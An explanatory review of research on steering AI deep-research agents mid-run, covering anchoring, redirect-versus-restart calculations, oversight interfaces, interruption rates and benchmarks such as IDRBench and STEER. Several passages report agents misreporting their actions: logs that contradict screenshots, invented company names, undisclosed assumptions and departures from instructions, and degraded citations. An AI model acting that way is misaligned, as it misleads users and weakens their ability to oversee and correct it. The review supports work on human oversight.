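The 60% figure probably overstates the risk in a product such as ChatGPT. In the main experiment, the researchers inserted the correction into the model's own reasoning, where a model might well reject it. The models did better when the correction arrived as an ordinary user message. They did slightly better still when the researchers left the correction in the reasoning but added a sentence after it, written as if by the model, confirming that the correction came from the user. Adding this sentence solved the problem on the easier mathematics tests but not on the hardest one.

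Large models also do worse when users supply a task in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that 15 models performed 39% worse on average when the details arrived over several messages instead of all at once. The models made early assumptions, attempted an answer too soon and then relied on it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that frontier models still have this problem. They also trained small models to recover 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

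*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on full research reports. The researchers had five research agents, including OpenAI's o4-mini deep research and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, revise finished reports in response to feedback. When told of one missing item, the agents added it more than 90% of the time, but on average they also damaged 31% of what the report had already covered. OpenAI's agent made the requested change in 94% of cases, but the share of its cited claims that their sources supported fell by 10 to 17 percentage points.

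These agents followed the new request but lost older material that the user still wanted, which is the opposite problem to anchoring. Converting the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan roughly halved the damage for OpenAI's agent, but its citations still got worse. An agent that a user redirects mid-run might do better because it has no finished report to damage.

None of these tests redirected a current frontier agent partway through a long report. Larger and newer models probably anchor less than those tested in SteerSearch, but nobody has measured how often ChatGPT's deep research anchors.

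### Redirecting or restarting

A user who notices that a run has gone wrong can either redirect it or stop it and start again. Redirecting is usually quicker but riskier, because the run retains leftovers from the old goal.

Let T be the number of minutes a new run takes and p the chance that it produces a good report. Let r be the number of minutes the current run still needs after a redirection and q the chance that its report is good. The time already spent is gone either way, so it doesn't matter. Suppose the user can recognise a bad report and will start new runs until one succeeds. New runs then take T/p minutes on average. Redirecting takes r minutes, plus another T/p if it fails:

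redirect: r + (1 − q) × T/p

restart: T/p

Redirecting is quicker on average when r is less than q × T/p, which is the same as

q/r > p/T

The user should choose the option with the higher chance of success per minute. In the illustrative numbers below, a new run takes 20 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, which is a 4% chance of success per minute. Restarting until a run succeeds therefore takes 25 minutes on average.

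| Situation | Minutes left (r) | Chance of success (q) | Chance per minute | Average time if redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler burns oil, not gas | 8 | 70% | 8.8% | 15.5 minutes |
| The user lives in a flat | 12 | 60% | 5.0% | 22 minutes |
| The agent is researching the wrong person | 20 | 60% | 3.0% | 30 minutes |

The first two runs are worth redirecting because much of their evidence still applies. The third isn't, because the agent has to restart its research anyway, with a context full of facts about somebody else. When none of the evidence is reusable, r is about equal to T, so redirecting makes sense only if it is more likely to succeed than a new run.

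Users can't always tell how much work an agent will reuse. In Wu and colleagues' tests, continuing after a correction usually took less reasoning than starting again. But *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) describes an open-source research agent that plans, searches and writes the whole report again each time it gets feedback. Users of such a system wait as long after giving feedback as they would after a restart.

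The rule also assumes that the user can recognise a bad report, but leftovers can be hard to spot. A report may discuss flats throughout and still take its performance figure from detached houses. Suppose the redirected run in the flat example has a 60% chance of producing a good report, a 25% chance of producing a visibly bad one and a 15% chance of producing a bad one without the user noticing. For a new run, the chances are 80%, 15% and 5%. The user starts again only after a visibly bad report.

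| | Average time | Chance of ending with an unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 20/0.85 ≈ 23.5 minutes | 0.05/0.85 ≈ 6% |
| Redirect | 12 + 0.25 × 23.5 ≈ 17.9 minutes | 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.06 ≈ 16% |

Redirecting a run saves about 5.6 minutes compared with restarting it, but raises the chance of an unnoticed error by about 10.6 percentage points. Redirecting is therefore better if the user would lose less than about 53 minutes (5.6/0.106) to such an error. That might be true for someone choosing a bookshelf, but someone about to spend thousands of pounds on a heat pump should restart.

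Users can probably redirect an agent more successfully if they state the new question in full and say what to keep, drop and redo. Instead of just "I live in a flat", the heat pump user could write, "The question is now about flats. Keep Ofgem's prices, ignore the trials in detached houses and redo the comparison." Nobody has tested such wording on commercial research agents, but it addresses both anchoring and the loss of useful material.

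Sending several corrections together may also help. In Chen and colleagues' tests on finished reports, agents did less damage when one message covered several missing items, and they tended to undo earlier fixes when feedback came one item at a time. By the fourth version of a report, Perplexity's agent still satisfied only 66% of all the requests it had received.

A user who restarts should include the correction in a complete new request and send it in a new conversation. Repeating the original request and then correcting it would split the task across messages again, and staying in the old conversation would keep the agent's earlier answers in its context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models solving mathematics problems over several messages regained some of their lost accuracy when the researchers removed the models' earlier responses.

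A user who restarts can copy the addresses of useful pages from the first run into the new request and leave out the agent's conclusions. The heat pump user, for example, would keep the link to Ofgem's prices and have the agent work out again whether a heat pump would be cheaper in a flat.

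## What users need to see in order to intervene

Redirecting a run saves time only if the user notices a mistake early. Suppose the heat pump agent opens a field trial at minute 4 and notes its average S of 3.7, which leaves out the backup heater. A user who catches this at minute 5 loses a minute of work. By minute 18, the agent has compared the figure with the threshold, concluded that the pump is cheaper and written most of a report based on that conclusion.

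To catch the mistake in time, the user needs an interface that shows what the figure covers. They also have to be watching, and know enough to see that something is wrong. Finally, they need some way to act, such as a pause button. Let v be the chance that the interface shows a wrong turn in time, a the chance that the user then notices and recognises it, and b the chance that the product lets them do something about it. The chance of a timely correction is

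v × a × b

If the interface shows 80% of wrong turns and the user recognises a quarter of those, even a perfect pause button leads to corrections in only 20% of cases. ChatGPT users could not act on the wrong turns they noticed during a run until OpenAI let them interrupt it, but the button by itself did not make wrong turns more visible or easier to recognise.

### Following a run in InterDeepResearch

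In *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked eight frequent users of research agents to run a task of their own and say aloud when they would have liked to step in. The users had three complaints. They couldn't tell in any detail what the agent was doing. OpenAI's agent, for example, showed that it was searching or reading, but not what it was searching for. They also couldn't steer the agent once it had started, and tracing a conclusion in the finished report back to its evidence took too long.

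Pan and colleagues then built a research agent with three linked views of the run. A chat-style column describes each action and groups the actions into sessions, with summaries to mark progress. A graph shows every search, page read and note as a box, with solid lines from each result to the actions that used it. A third panel holds the source material, such as the text of a page. Clicking an action in one view brings it up in the others. The user can also select a sentence and press "Trace", which sends a separate agent back through the graph until it reaches the original source. The heat pump user could trace the 3.7 this way and read the trial's own definition of it.

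The user can stop the agent at any time and quote a piece of evidence in a message. In the paper's worked example, a headhunter is looking for the founders of a group of start-ups and sees the agent getting "file not found" errors for many companies. She checks the names against the official list, finds that the agent invented them, and tells it to follow the list. She could see the errors on the display, but she also had to suspect the names and know where to check them.

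Pan and colleagues first tested the system without any user on two benchmarks of difficult search questions, Xbench-DeepSearch-v1 and Seal-0. It scored higher than the research products from Perplexity and Google, so the extra structure doesn't seem to have made it much less capable.

The researchers then had 15 frequent users try it on a task from a prepared list, such as finding games built around AI, and on a task of their own. On five-point scales, the average ratings were 4.80 for being able to follow the agent's process, 4.40 for steering it and 4.27 for finding things in the material. But the participants could compare the display only with their memories of other products, and the researchers didn't count how many of the agent's mistakes they caught. The study is good evidence that people like this kind of display, but much weaker evidence that it helps them intervene well.

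Besides being able to send messages, one participant wanted to delete parts of the agent's earlier context, and another wanted to edit what it had already gathered. Either would help users deal with old material that can lead a redirected agent back to its previous question.

### Pausing and editing in ResearStudio and Deep Cognition

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes an agent that allows edits of this kind. One model plans and another carries out the steps. Both work in a folder that the user can open, and the plan is one of the files in it. Pressing pause halts every call to the language models. The user can then change the plan, correct a data file or run commands before pressing resume. The heat pump user could replace 3.7 with 3.4 in the agent's notes, but would also have to fix any draft that already used the wrong figure.

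Yang and Weng tested ResearStudio only without human intervention. On GAIA, which was also used to test Magentic-UI, it averaged 69.7% or 70.9% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 67.4% for OpenAI's deep research. This shows that a system built for human control can also do well without human help. Yang and Weng acknowledge that they haven't measured the benefit of intervening, that users need expertise to spot subtle errors, and that constant monitoring can be demanding.

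Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*, did measure what happens when people intervene. Their system, Deep Cognition, shows its reasoning, its search queries and the growing draft. Users can pause it at any moment, change the queries, name pages it should read or edit the draft. Thirteen graduate students each spent up to 30 minutes using it on a question of their own, and put the same question to the research products of Google, OpenAI and xAI (Grok 3). Gemini came closest to Deep Cognition in the students' ratings of the reports:

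| Average rating out of 5 | Deep Cognition with the student | Deep Cognition alone | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Up-to-date material | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Coverage | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Depth | 3.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Relevance | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Helpfulness | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The students' involvement brought a weak agent to roughly the level of a strong one that nobody had steered. Someone choosing a product may therefore gain as much from a better agent as from better controls, without spending half an hour steering it. The students did rate Deep Cognition higher than Gemini on whether it was worth the effort (4.52 to 4.08). But they also gave Gemini 3.77 for real-time intervention, even though, as Ye and colleagues point out, its users couldn't interrupt a run. These ratings may partly reflect a general impression of each product.

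A second test used 22 questions from BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese benchmark of difficult browsing questions. Deep Cognition answered 9 correctly by itself, 10 with help from four people with middle-school-level knowledge, and 16 with help from four people at graduate level. Both groups could see the process and interrupt it, so the difference suggests the user's judgement matters a great deal. But the test was small and did not include graduate-level users searching without the agent, who might have found many of the answers themselves.

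The students were most involved when clarifying the question, supplying references they knew about and steering the agent towards promising pages. They tended to leave it alone while it reasoned and summarised. That saves effort, but an agent can misreport its sources when it summarises them.

### Errors in plain view

Even a detailed display doesn't ensure that users see what has gone wrong. Magentic-UI shows screenshots and a description of every action. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used it for the pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside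 Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The researchers next showed 12 people tasks the agent had finished and asked whether the answers were right. When the answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The participants' explanations support the same ranking, though, because those who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the process looked reasonable. In a final test with 12 people, an interface based on the checklist helped them find errors faster but not much more accurately, and when they missed an error they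 were more confident that the agent was right.

The heat pump user would see the agent follow a reasonable process, searching for British field trials, opening a good one and noting its result. The user could catch a problem much more easily from an entry under assumptions, such as "S excludes the backup heater". *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for automated monitors that look for such choices, including assumptions the agent made where the request was incomplete and departures from instructions that it never mentioned to the user.

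The agent's account of its actions can also be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. The most common error was a mismatch between the log and the screen. In one case, the log recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July. A research agent could note that a trial included the backup heater when it didn't, so the display needs to include the source passage as well as the note.

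### The cost of watching

Watching a 30-minute run from start to finish takes up the 30 minutes that delegation was supposed to save. Eight of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review it. In Zhou and colleagues' interviews, six of the eight participants said they could take control but were still unsure when to check. One said that if they had to check every step, they would "rather do it myself".

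Programmers have more experience of this trade-off than most people. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all the developers reported both a reduced workload and this level of demand.

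People also become less attentive the longer they work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites an observation of four software engineers whose engagement declined during a task, and interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before acting. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

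Anthropic published these figures to support replacing such requests with an automated check, and the testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects. The decline is still a warning for research agents, which can make dozens of searches in a run. A user who reads a line about each search will probably be skimming by the time an important one appears.

### How often people interrupt

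The best data on interruptions comes from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Experienced users also let Claude act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving every step and start watching for trouble. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

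Users often interrupt an agent that hasn't made a mistake. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and changed their requirements in 5%. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Users also make most of their corrections to coding agents after the agent stops. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns but pushed back on the agent's response after about 46% of their prompts. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so waiting for the response delays a correction very little, but a research agent's user may have to wait half an hour.

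This difference in length makes it hard to apply the interruption rates to research runs. If a run counts as one turn, a rate of 9% means about one interruption in every 11 runs. If people instead interrupt at a steady rate per minute, a 20-minute run, which is as long as about 27 median turns, would get 2.4 interruptions. The second estimate is too high because a few very long turns make the average turn longer than the median. The two estimates differ by a factor of 27, so they are little use for predicting how often ChatGPT's users interrupt, and there seem to be no comparable figures for research agents.

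Coding data probably also overstates how well people can supervise research. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, but no quick test shows that a field trial left out the backup heater. Anthropic similarly suggests that people may be slower to move from approving steps to watching for trouble in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. Developers' reasons for intervening may apply better to research. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), which also happens in research runs.

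### Pausing at chosen points

An agent that pauses at a few chosen points lets the user stop watching in between. Zhou and colleagues developed a method for choosing those points. For each possible schedule of pauses, it estimates the time the user would spend checking the work, finding the first error and correcting it, plus the time the agent would spend redoing the work. It then picks the schedule with the lowest expected total.

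In a test of the method, 48 people supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Pausing at the chosen points took 13.5% less time than checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The errors in these tasks were definite, such as picking up the wrong ingredient. The method depends on users being able to tell at each pause whether the agent has made an error, which is much less certain in research.

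A simplified version shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a run takes L minutes, has a chance w of taking one wrong turn at a random moment, and pauses for n evenly spaced checks, the last of them at the end. Each check takes c minutes and always catches the error. The agent then has to redo everything since the wrong turn, which on average is half the interval between checks. The expected cost in minutes is

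nc + wL/(2n)

With a 20-minute run, a 50% chance of a wrong turn and one-minute checks, the costs are:

| Supervision | Checking | Wasted work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at the end only | 1 | 5 | 6 minutes |
| Check halfway and at the end | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 minutes |
| Check four times | 4 | 1.25 | 5.25 minutes |
| Watch throughout | 20 | 0 | 20 minutes |

Checking once, halfway through, gives most of the benefit. According to the formula, a 45-second coding turn with the same chance of going wrong is best checked only at the end, which matches how programmers behave.

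Now suppose the halfway check catches an existing error only with probability s, while the check at the end still catches everything. An error missed halfway wastes ten more minutes, so the total for two checks becomes 7 − 2.5s minutes. If s is more than 0.4, this is less than the 6 minutes for checking only at the end. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist. They were judging finished answers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a pause may be worthwhile only if the agent presents the right information.

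Users also respond differently depending on what the agent asks. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Plans may contain more to object to, but people seem willing to engage with an occasional substantive question. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Those who had intervened because an agent changed more than they asked were more likely to want a pause when it departed from the plan.

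In the heat pump run, a good time to pause would be after the agent has collected its figures and before it compares them. The user could then see each figure, its source and what the figure includes, along with anything the agent looked for but couldn't find. Redirecting the agent is safer at this point because it hasn't yet written a conclusion. If a product doesn't offer such a pause, the user can split the job into two runs, one that collects only the figures and their sources, and another that writes the report from the figures the user has checked.

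## Whether steering keeps a report on the user's question

Users put effort into pausing a run, answering an agent's questions and correcting its course, partly to get a report closer to what they wanted. To test whether this works, researchers need a standard for what the user wanted, which can be a reference report that represents the ideal result or a list of topics the report should cover.

A report can miss either standard by leaving out things the user wanted or by including things they didn't. Recall is the share of the wanted material that the report contains, and precision is the share of the report's material that the user wanted. Suppose the heat pump user wants five topics and the report covers four, so its recall is 80%. If 12 of its 20 main points concern those topics and the other eight are about grants, its precision is 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

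F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.69. An agent can't get a high F1 score by writing a very long report that covers everything, because its precision would drop.

### How IDRBench measures focus

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of steering on full research reports. It uses 100 existing research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, from 22 fields. Each task came with a detailed request and a reference report. A language model shortened the requests by 10% to 90%, which left the agent something to ask about.

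One original request, for example, is for an analysis of the Japanese comic and cartoon series *Saint Seiya*, including each important character's power, techniques, main storylines and fate. The short version is only for an overview of the armour classes and the roles of their representative characters. The reference report stays the same, so the agent has to guess the missing details or ask for them.

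Seven models did every task twice in the same open-source research agent, once without asking the user questions and once with questions allowed. When questions were allowed, the agent could ask at most one round during planning, three during research and one during writing, with one or two questions per round. The model decided each time whether a question was worth interrupting the user. GPT-5.1 played the user. It could see the reference report and was told to use short answers to steer the agent towards a similar report, without mentioning that the reference report existed.

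The overall score is the average of five measures, each out of 100. One compares the two reports as wholes. Software converts each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the cosine between the lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated:

similarity = (1 + cosine) / 2

A cosine of 0 therefore still earns 50 points, so a similarity of 85 is less impressive than it looks.

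Three more measures are F1 scores for sentences, paragraphs and passages of 300 tokens. A sentence matches one in the other report if their similarity is at least 0.8. Recall is the share of the reference report's sentences that have a match in the new report, and precision is the share of the new report's sentences that have a match in the reference.

The last measure, aspect coverage, goes back to the original detailed request. A model lists between 8 and 20 things the request asked for, and GPT-4.1 marks both reports from 0 to 5 on each. The new report's score for an aspect is

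new report's mark / reference report's mark, up to a maximum of 1

and the measure is the average over all aspects. If the reference gets 4 for describing the characters' fates and the new report gets 3, the score is 0.75. If the reference gets only 2, the new report needs only 2 for full credit.

### What the questions achieved

All seven models improved on all five measures when they could ask questions:

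| Model | Score without questions | With questions | Gain | Tasks better / worse | Rounds used | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 3.4 | 63 / 24 | 1.3 | $0.47 → $0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 5.0 | 77 / 18 | 1.9 | $0.99 → $2.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 79.9 | 6.4 | 72 / 21 | 3.4 | $0.39 → $0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 5.3 | 74 / 23 | 2.7 | $0.15 → $0.19 |
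| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 75.5 | 8.0 | 77 / 16 | 1.1 | $0.19 → $0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 5.7 | 65 / 31 | 3.1 | $0.14 → $0.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | 11.0 | 93 / 6 | 4.6 | $0.02 → $0.03 |

The average gain was 6.39 points (95% confidence interval 5.09 to 7.82). Scores rose in 74.4% of the 700 comparisons, fell in 19.9% and changed by no more than half a point in the rest. Many of the declines could be due to chance rather than the questions, because the researchers ran each version only once and an agent that does the same task twice will produce two different reports even if nobody steers it. But chance should produce about as many improvements as declines, so it can't explain why improvements were nearly four times as common.

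Weaker models generally gained more in IDRBench, probably because they had more room to improve. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), however, found in *IntentRL* that stronger research agents gained more from clarification. They trained a separate model to ask all the questions before the research began, then gave the improved request to different research agents. In IDRBench, a weak model has to ask the questions as well as use the answers. The two studies also scored reports differently, and a score that measures resemblance to one report leaves little room to show how much a strong agent improves with a better request.

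The strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude, gained very little on aspect coverage, rising from 95.6 to 96.8 and from 95.9 to 98.0, while Llama rose from 53.1 to 66.5. By the judge's scores, GPT-5.1 and Claude covered nearly everything in the original request even when they saw only a shortened version and didn't ask questions. Most of their overall gain came from resembling the reference report more closely. That resemblance could still matter to a user, since aspect coverage doesn't penalise a report for including unwanted material.

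Asking more questions didn't reliably lead to larger gains or higher costs. Grok gained 8.0 points with about one round of questions per report, while Qwen gained 5.7 with three. Claude's cost more than doubled with fewer than two rounds, so most of the extra money was probably spent on additional research rather than on the questions. The cost figures don't include the user's time.

### Early and late intervention

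To find out when questions help most, the researchers allowed them at only one stage, using 30 of the tasks and two models that asked a lot:

| When the agent could ask | Maximum rounds | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| Planning only | 1 | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| Research only | 3 | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Writing only | 1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| All stages | 5 | 78.4 | 63.2 |

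Planning was the best single stage for asking questions with both models, even though the research stage allowed three times as many rounds. For Gemini, the half-point difference between planning and research could be due to chance. Asking at every stage scored highest, but it also allowed the most rounds, so the test can't show whether spreading questions out is better than asking them all at the start.

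The two models also differed in how much they gained from asking questions after the planning stage. Llama gained 8.8 points when it asked only during planning and 9.7 when it asked at every stage, while Gemini gained 2.1 and 4.7. A user who can answer questions only at the start might therefore get most of the benefit with one agent and less than half with another.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested timing more directly, although not on research reports. They removed one piece of information from a request and supplied it after a set share of the actions the task normally takes. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts:

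| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | In the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in short tasks with software tools | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Which data to use, in the same kind of task | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, in code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal late did not help. The researchers conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their code repair results contradict this, since agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a run still did much better than those that never learned it. They say late clarification failed in the tool tasks because most of these tasks have a single correct approach and take only 6 to 20 actions, so a wrong start wastes most of the run.

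A research run could resemble either kind of task. If the heat pump user mentions the flat when the agent has one search left, the agent can't do much about it, but a late correction could still fix the report if there is time to look for new trials.

### From answering questions to taking control

Users in IDRBench only answered questions that the agent stopped to ask, on topics it had chosen. A user who steers unprompted has to notice a problem first, and the agent then has to handle a message it didn't ask for. The answers in IDRBench also filled in details of the same request, so the benchmark hardly tests answer-target anchoring, in which an agent finds evidence for a new question but still answers the earlier one. The results support the claim that agents can use information about the user's wishes partway through a run, but they don't show that adding a pause button would raise scores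 by 6.39 points.

The simulated user, though, had instructions to redirect the agent to the main focus of the reference report if the agent asked about something minor. Some of the gain may therefore have come from information the simulated user volunteered.

A more serious problem is that the simulated user knew what the finished report should look like. The real heat pump user may not know that the treatment of backup heaters matters, so they couldn't tell the agent to cover it. Feng and colleagues checked whether the simulated user was dictating the report's contents. On average, its answers shared fewer than five consecutive words with the reference, and GPT-5.5 classified 97.9% of them as preferences rather than content. Cutting the material the simulated user could see to 10–20% of its length lowered Gemini's score by only 1.2 points. Copying therefore doesn't explain the gains. But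 a simulated user who sees even a short summary of the right report knows which topics matter, and real users often have to discover that.

The researchers also had two people answer Gemini's questions on ten tasks. The average score was 71.3 without questions, 76.8 with the people's answers and 78.4 with the simulated user's. Their answers produced about three-quarters of the simulated gain, but ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The tasks also weren't their own, so they had to answer for an imagined user.

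Larger studies of customer service show that simulated users can distort results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do the same 165 tasks as 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

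In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. IDRBench's finding that answers bring reports closer to what the user wants probably holds for real users, since the two people's answers helped too, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

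Finally, a report can match the reference without being true. IDRBench took its tasks from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), whose reference reports came from Gemini Deep Research in April 2025. When Du, Xu and colleagues tested Gemini's reports, the cited page supported the claim in only 81.4% of cases. An agent can therefore earn credit for repeating an unsupported claim and lose credit for correcting it. Using newer evidence could also lower its score. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) still used these reference reports as the standard when evaluating another agent in September 2026.

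IDRBench's results are therefore evidence about focus, not reliability. Even the evidence about focus depends on one report representing what the user wanted, although several different reports might have satisfied the same person.

### STEER

STEER, a system unrelated to SteerSearch, instead measures focus against a list of topics. Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues (2026) presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*. STEER divides a question into branches, researches them and divides them again. Before each division, it decides whether to continue alone or pause and show the user the possible branches. The user can then choose among them and suggest others.

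STEER pauses if the expected gain is greater than the cost of interrupting:

gain = sum of (research cost − expected usefulness) over the branches the user would probably reject

cost of interrupting = C × (1 + n/T)

C represents how much the user dislikes interruptions, n is the number of times STEER has already paused in the current main branch, and T is the number of questions the user will tolerate there.

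Suppose STEER divides the heat pump question into three branches at each of three levels, with C set to 0.7. It predicts that the user will reject a branch on grants and estimates the branch's usefulness at 0.15. At the top level, researching that branch would involve 13 sub-questions (1 + 3 + 9). STEER scores the work of researching N sub-questions as N/(N + 1), which is 0.93 here. The gain from asking the user is 0.93 − 0.15 = 0.78, which is above C, so STEER pauses. One level down, a similar branch would contain only four sub-questions and score 0.80. The gain would be 0.65, which is below C, so STEER would continue without asking.

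The rule therefore favours early questions, because an unwanted branch wastes more work near the start. It also makes repeated questions harder to justify. If the user will answer one question per main branch, a second question in the same branch carries a penalty of 1.4.

However, the formula counts only what the user saves by rejecting branches, not the value of branches the user might add, such as one on heat pump tariffs. STEER could therefore fail to ask when the user has something important to contribute.

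Ai and colleagues tested STEER on 200 questions, each paired with at least one invented user. Each user had a written description and a list of five to eight topics they expected the report to cover. A judge model gave each topic 0, 1 or 2 points, and the report's alignment score, a measure of recall, was the percentage of the available points it earned. The judge also calculated the percentage of the report's key points that related to any of the topics, which measures precision.

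| System | Information about the user at the start | Alignment | Relevant key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | None | 66.6% | 78.4% |
| GPT-Researcher | Full description | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| Open Deep Research | Full description | 77.2% | 86.1% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini deep research | Full description | 75.7% | 86.0% |
| STEER | First sentence of the description | 85.7% | 86.5% |

STEER covered more of what the user wanted than the other systems did, but its reports contained almost the same share of unwanted material as the next best system's. Giving GPT-Researcher a full description of the user's situation raised its alignment by 12.9 points, about twice the 6.2 points by which STEER still led it. A user who can't or doesn't want to answer questions during a run may therefore get much of the benefit by describing their situation at the start.

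The comparison also favoured STEER because the simulated user had the list of topics that the judge later used to grade the report. More than 97% of the branches it kept were relevant, and it never gave up or contradicted itself. Alignment was higher in settings where the simulated user kept more of the relevant branches (a correlation of 0.81), so someone less sure of what they want would probably benefit less.

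The judge's marks are also weak evidence, because they correlated only modestly (0.34) with human marks for the same topics. Twelve graduate students gave clearer support. Using the descriptions and topic lists, they compared STEER's reports with those of other systems 58 times, and preferred STEER's in 86% to 90% of comparisons for serving the user's interests and in about 83% for staying on topic. But none of them had steered the agent, and they were judging on behalf of an invented user.

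STEER paused about ten times in a typical run with C at 0, and fewer than two times with C at 0.8 or above. Alignment generally fell as pauses became rarer, although setting C to 0.7 gave a good compromise, with fewer than three pauses on average. When a language model decided when to pause instead of the formula, it paused far more often than the user would tolerate.

Steering towards a user's interests can also make a report one-sided. To prevent this, STEER includes one "wild-card" question outside the user's apparent interests each time it proposes branches. For someone convinced that heat pumps save money, that question might be about households whose bills rose.

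### Agents that ask and users who interrupt

An agent that asks the user questions during a run spares them from watching all of it, and can also raise choices they don't know about. For example, if the agent finds that some field trials include the backup heater and others don't, it can ask which figure the user needs. A user who has never heard of backup heaters would have no reason to interrupt.

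Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, tested whether agents succeed more often when they ask users questions. The simulated users communicated badly, had limited patience and sometimes changed their goals without saying so. In web shopping, agents succeeded in 52.5% of tasks without asking and 58.0% with the best method of asking. In retail customer service, success rose from 49.9% to 71.6%. One way of choosing questions lowered success in web shopping to 45.6%. The researchers attribute the larger gain in customer service to misunderstandings having more serious consequences there.

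This approach works only if the agent recognises that it needs to ask. An agent that is confidently researching the wrong person won't stop to check. Gulati and colleagues also ran 100 sessions of office work with each of three models, and the models could ask about missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Luo and colleagues found that the question features built into commercial research agents often failed to draw out enough of what users wanted, although their own specially trained model did better.

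A user who can interrupt a run can correct a mistake the agent hasn't noticed. They can also change their mind, rule out a path they know is useless or add knowledge the agent lacks. Yang and Weng say they built ResearStudio partly because there was no way to add expert knowledge during a run. These advantages depend on the user noticing the problem.

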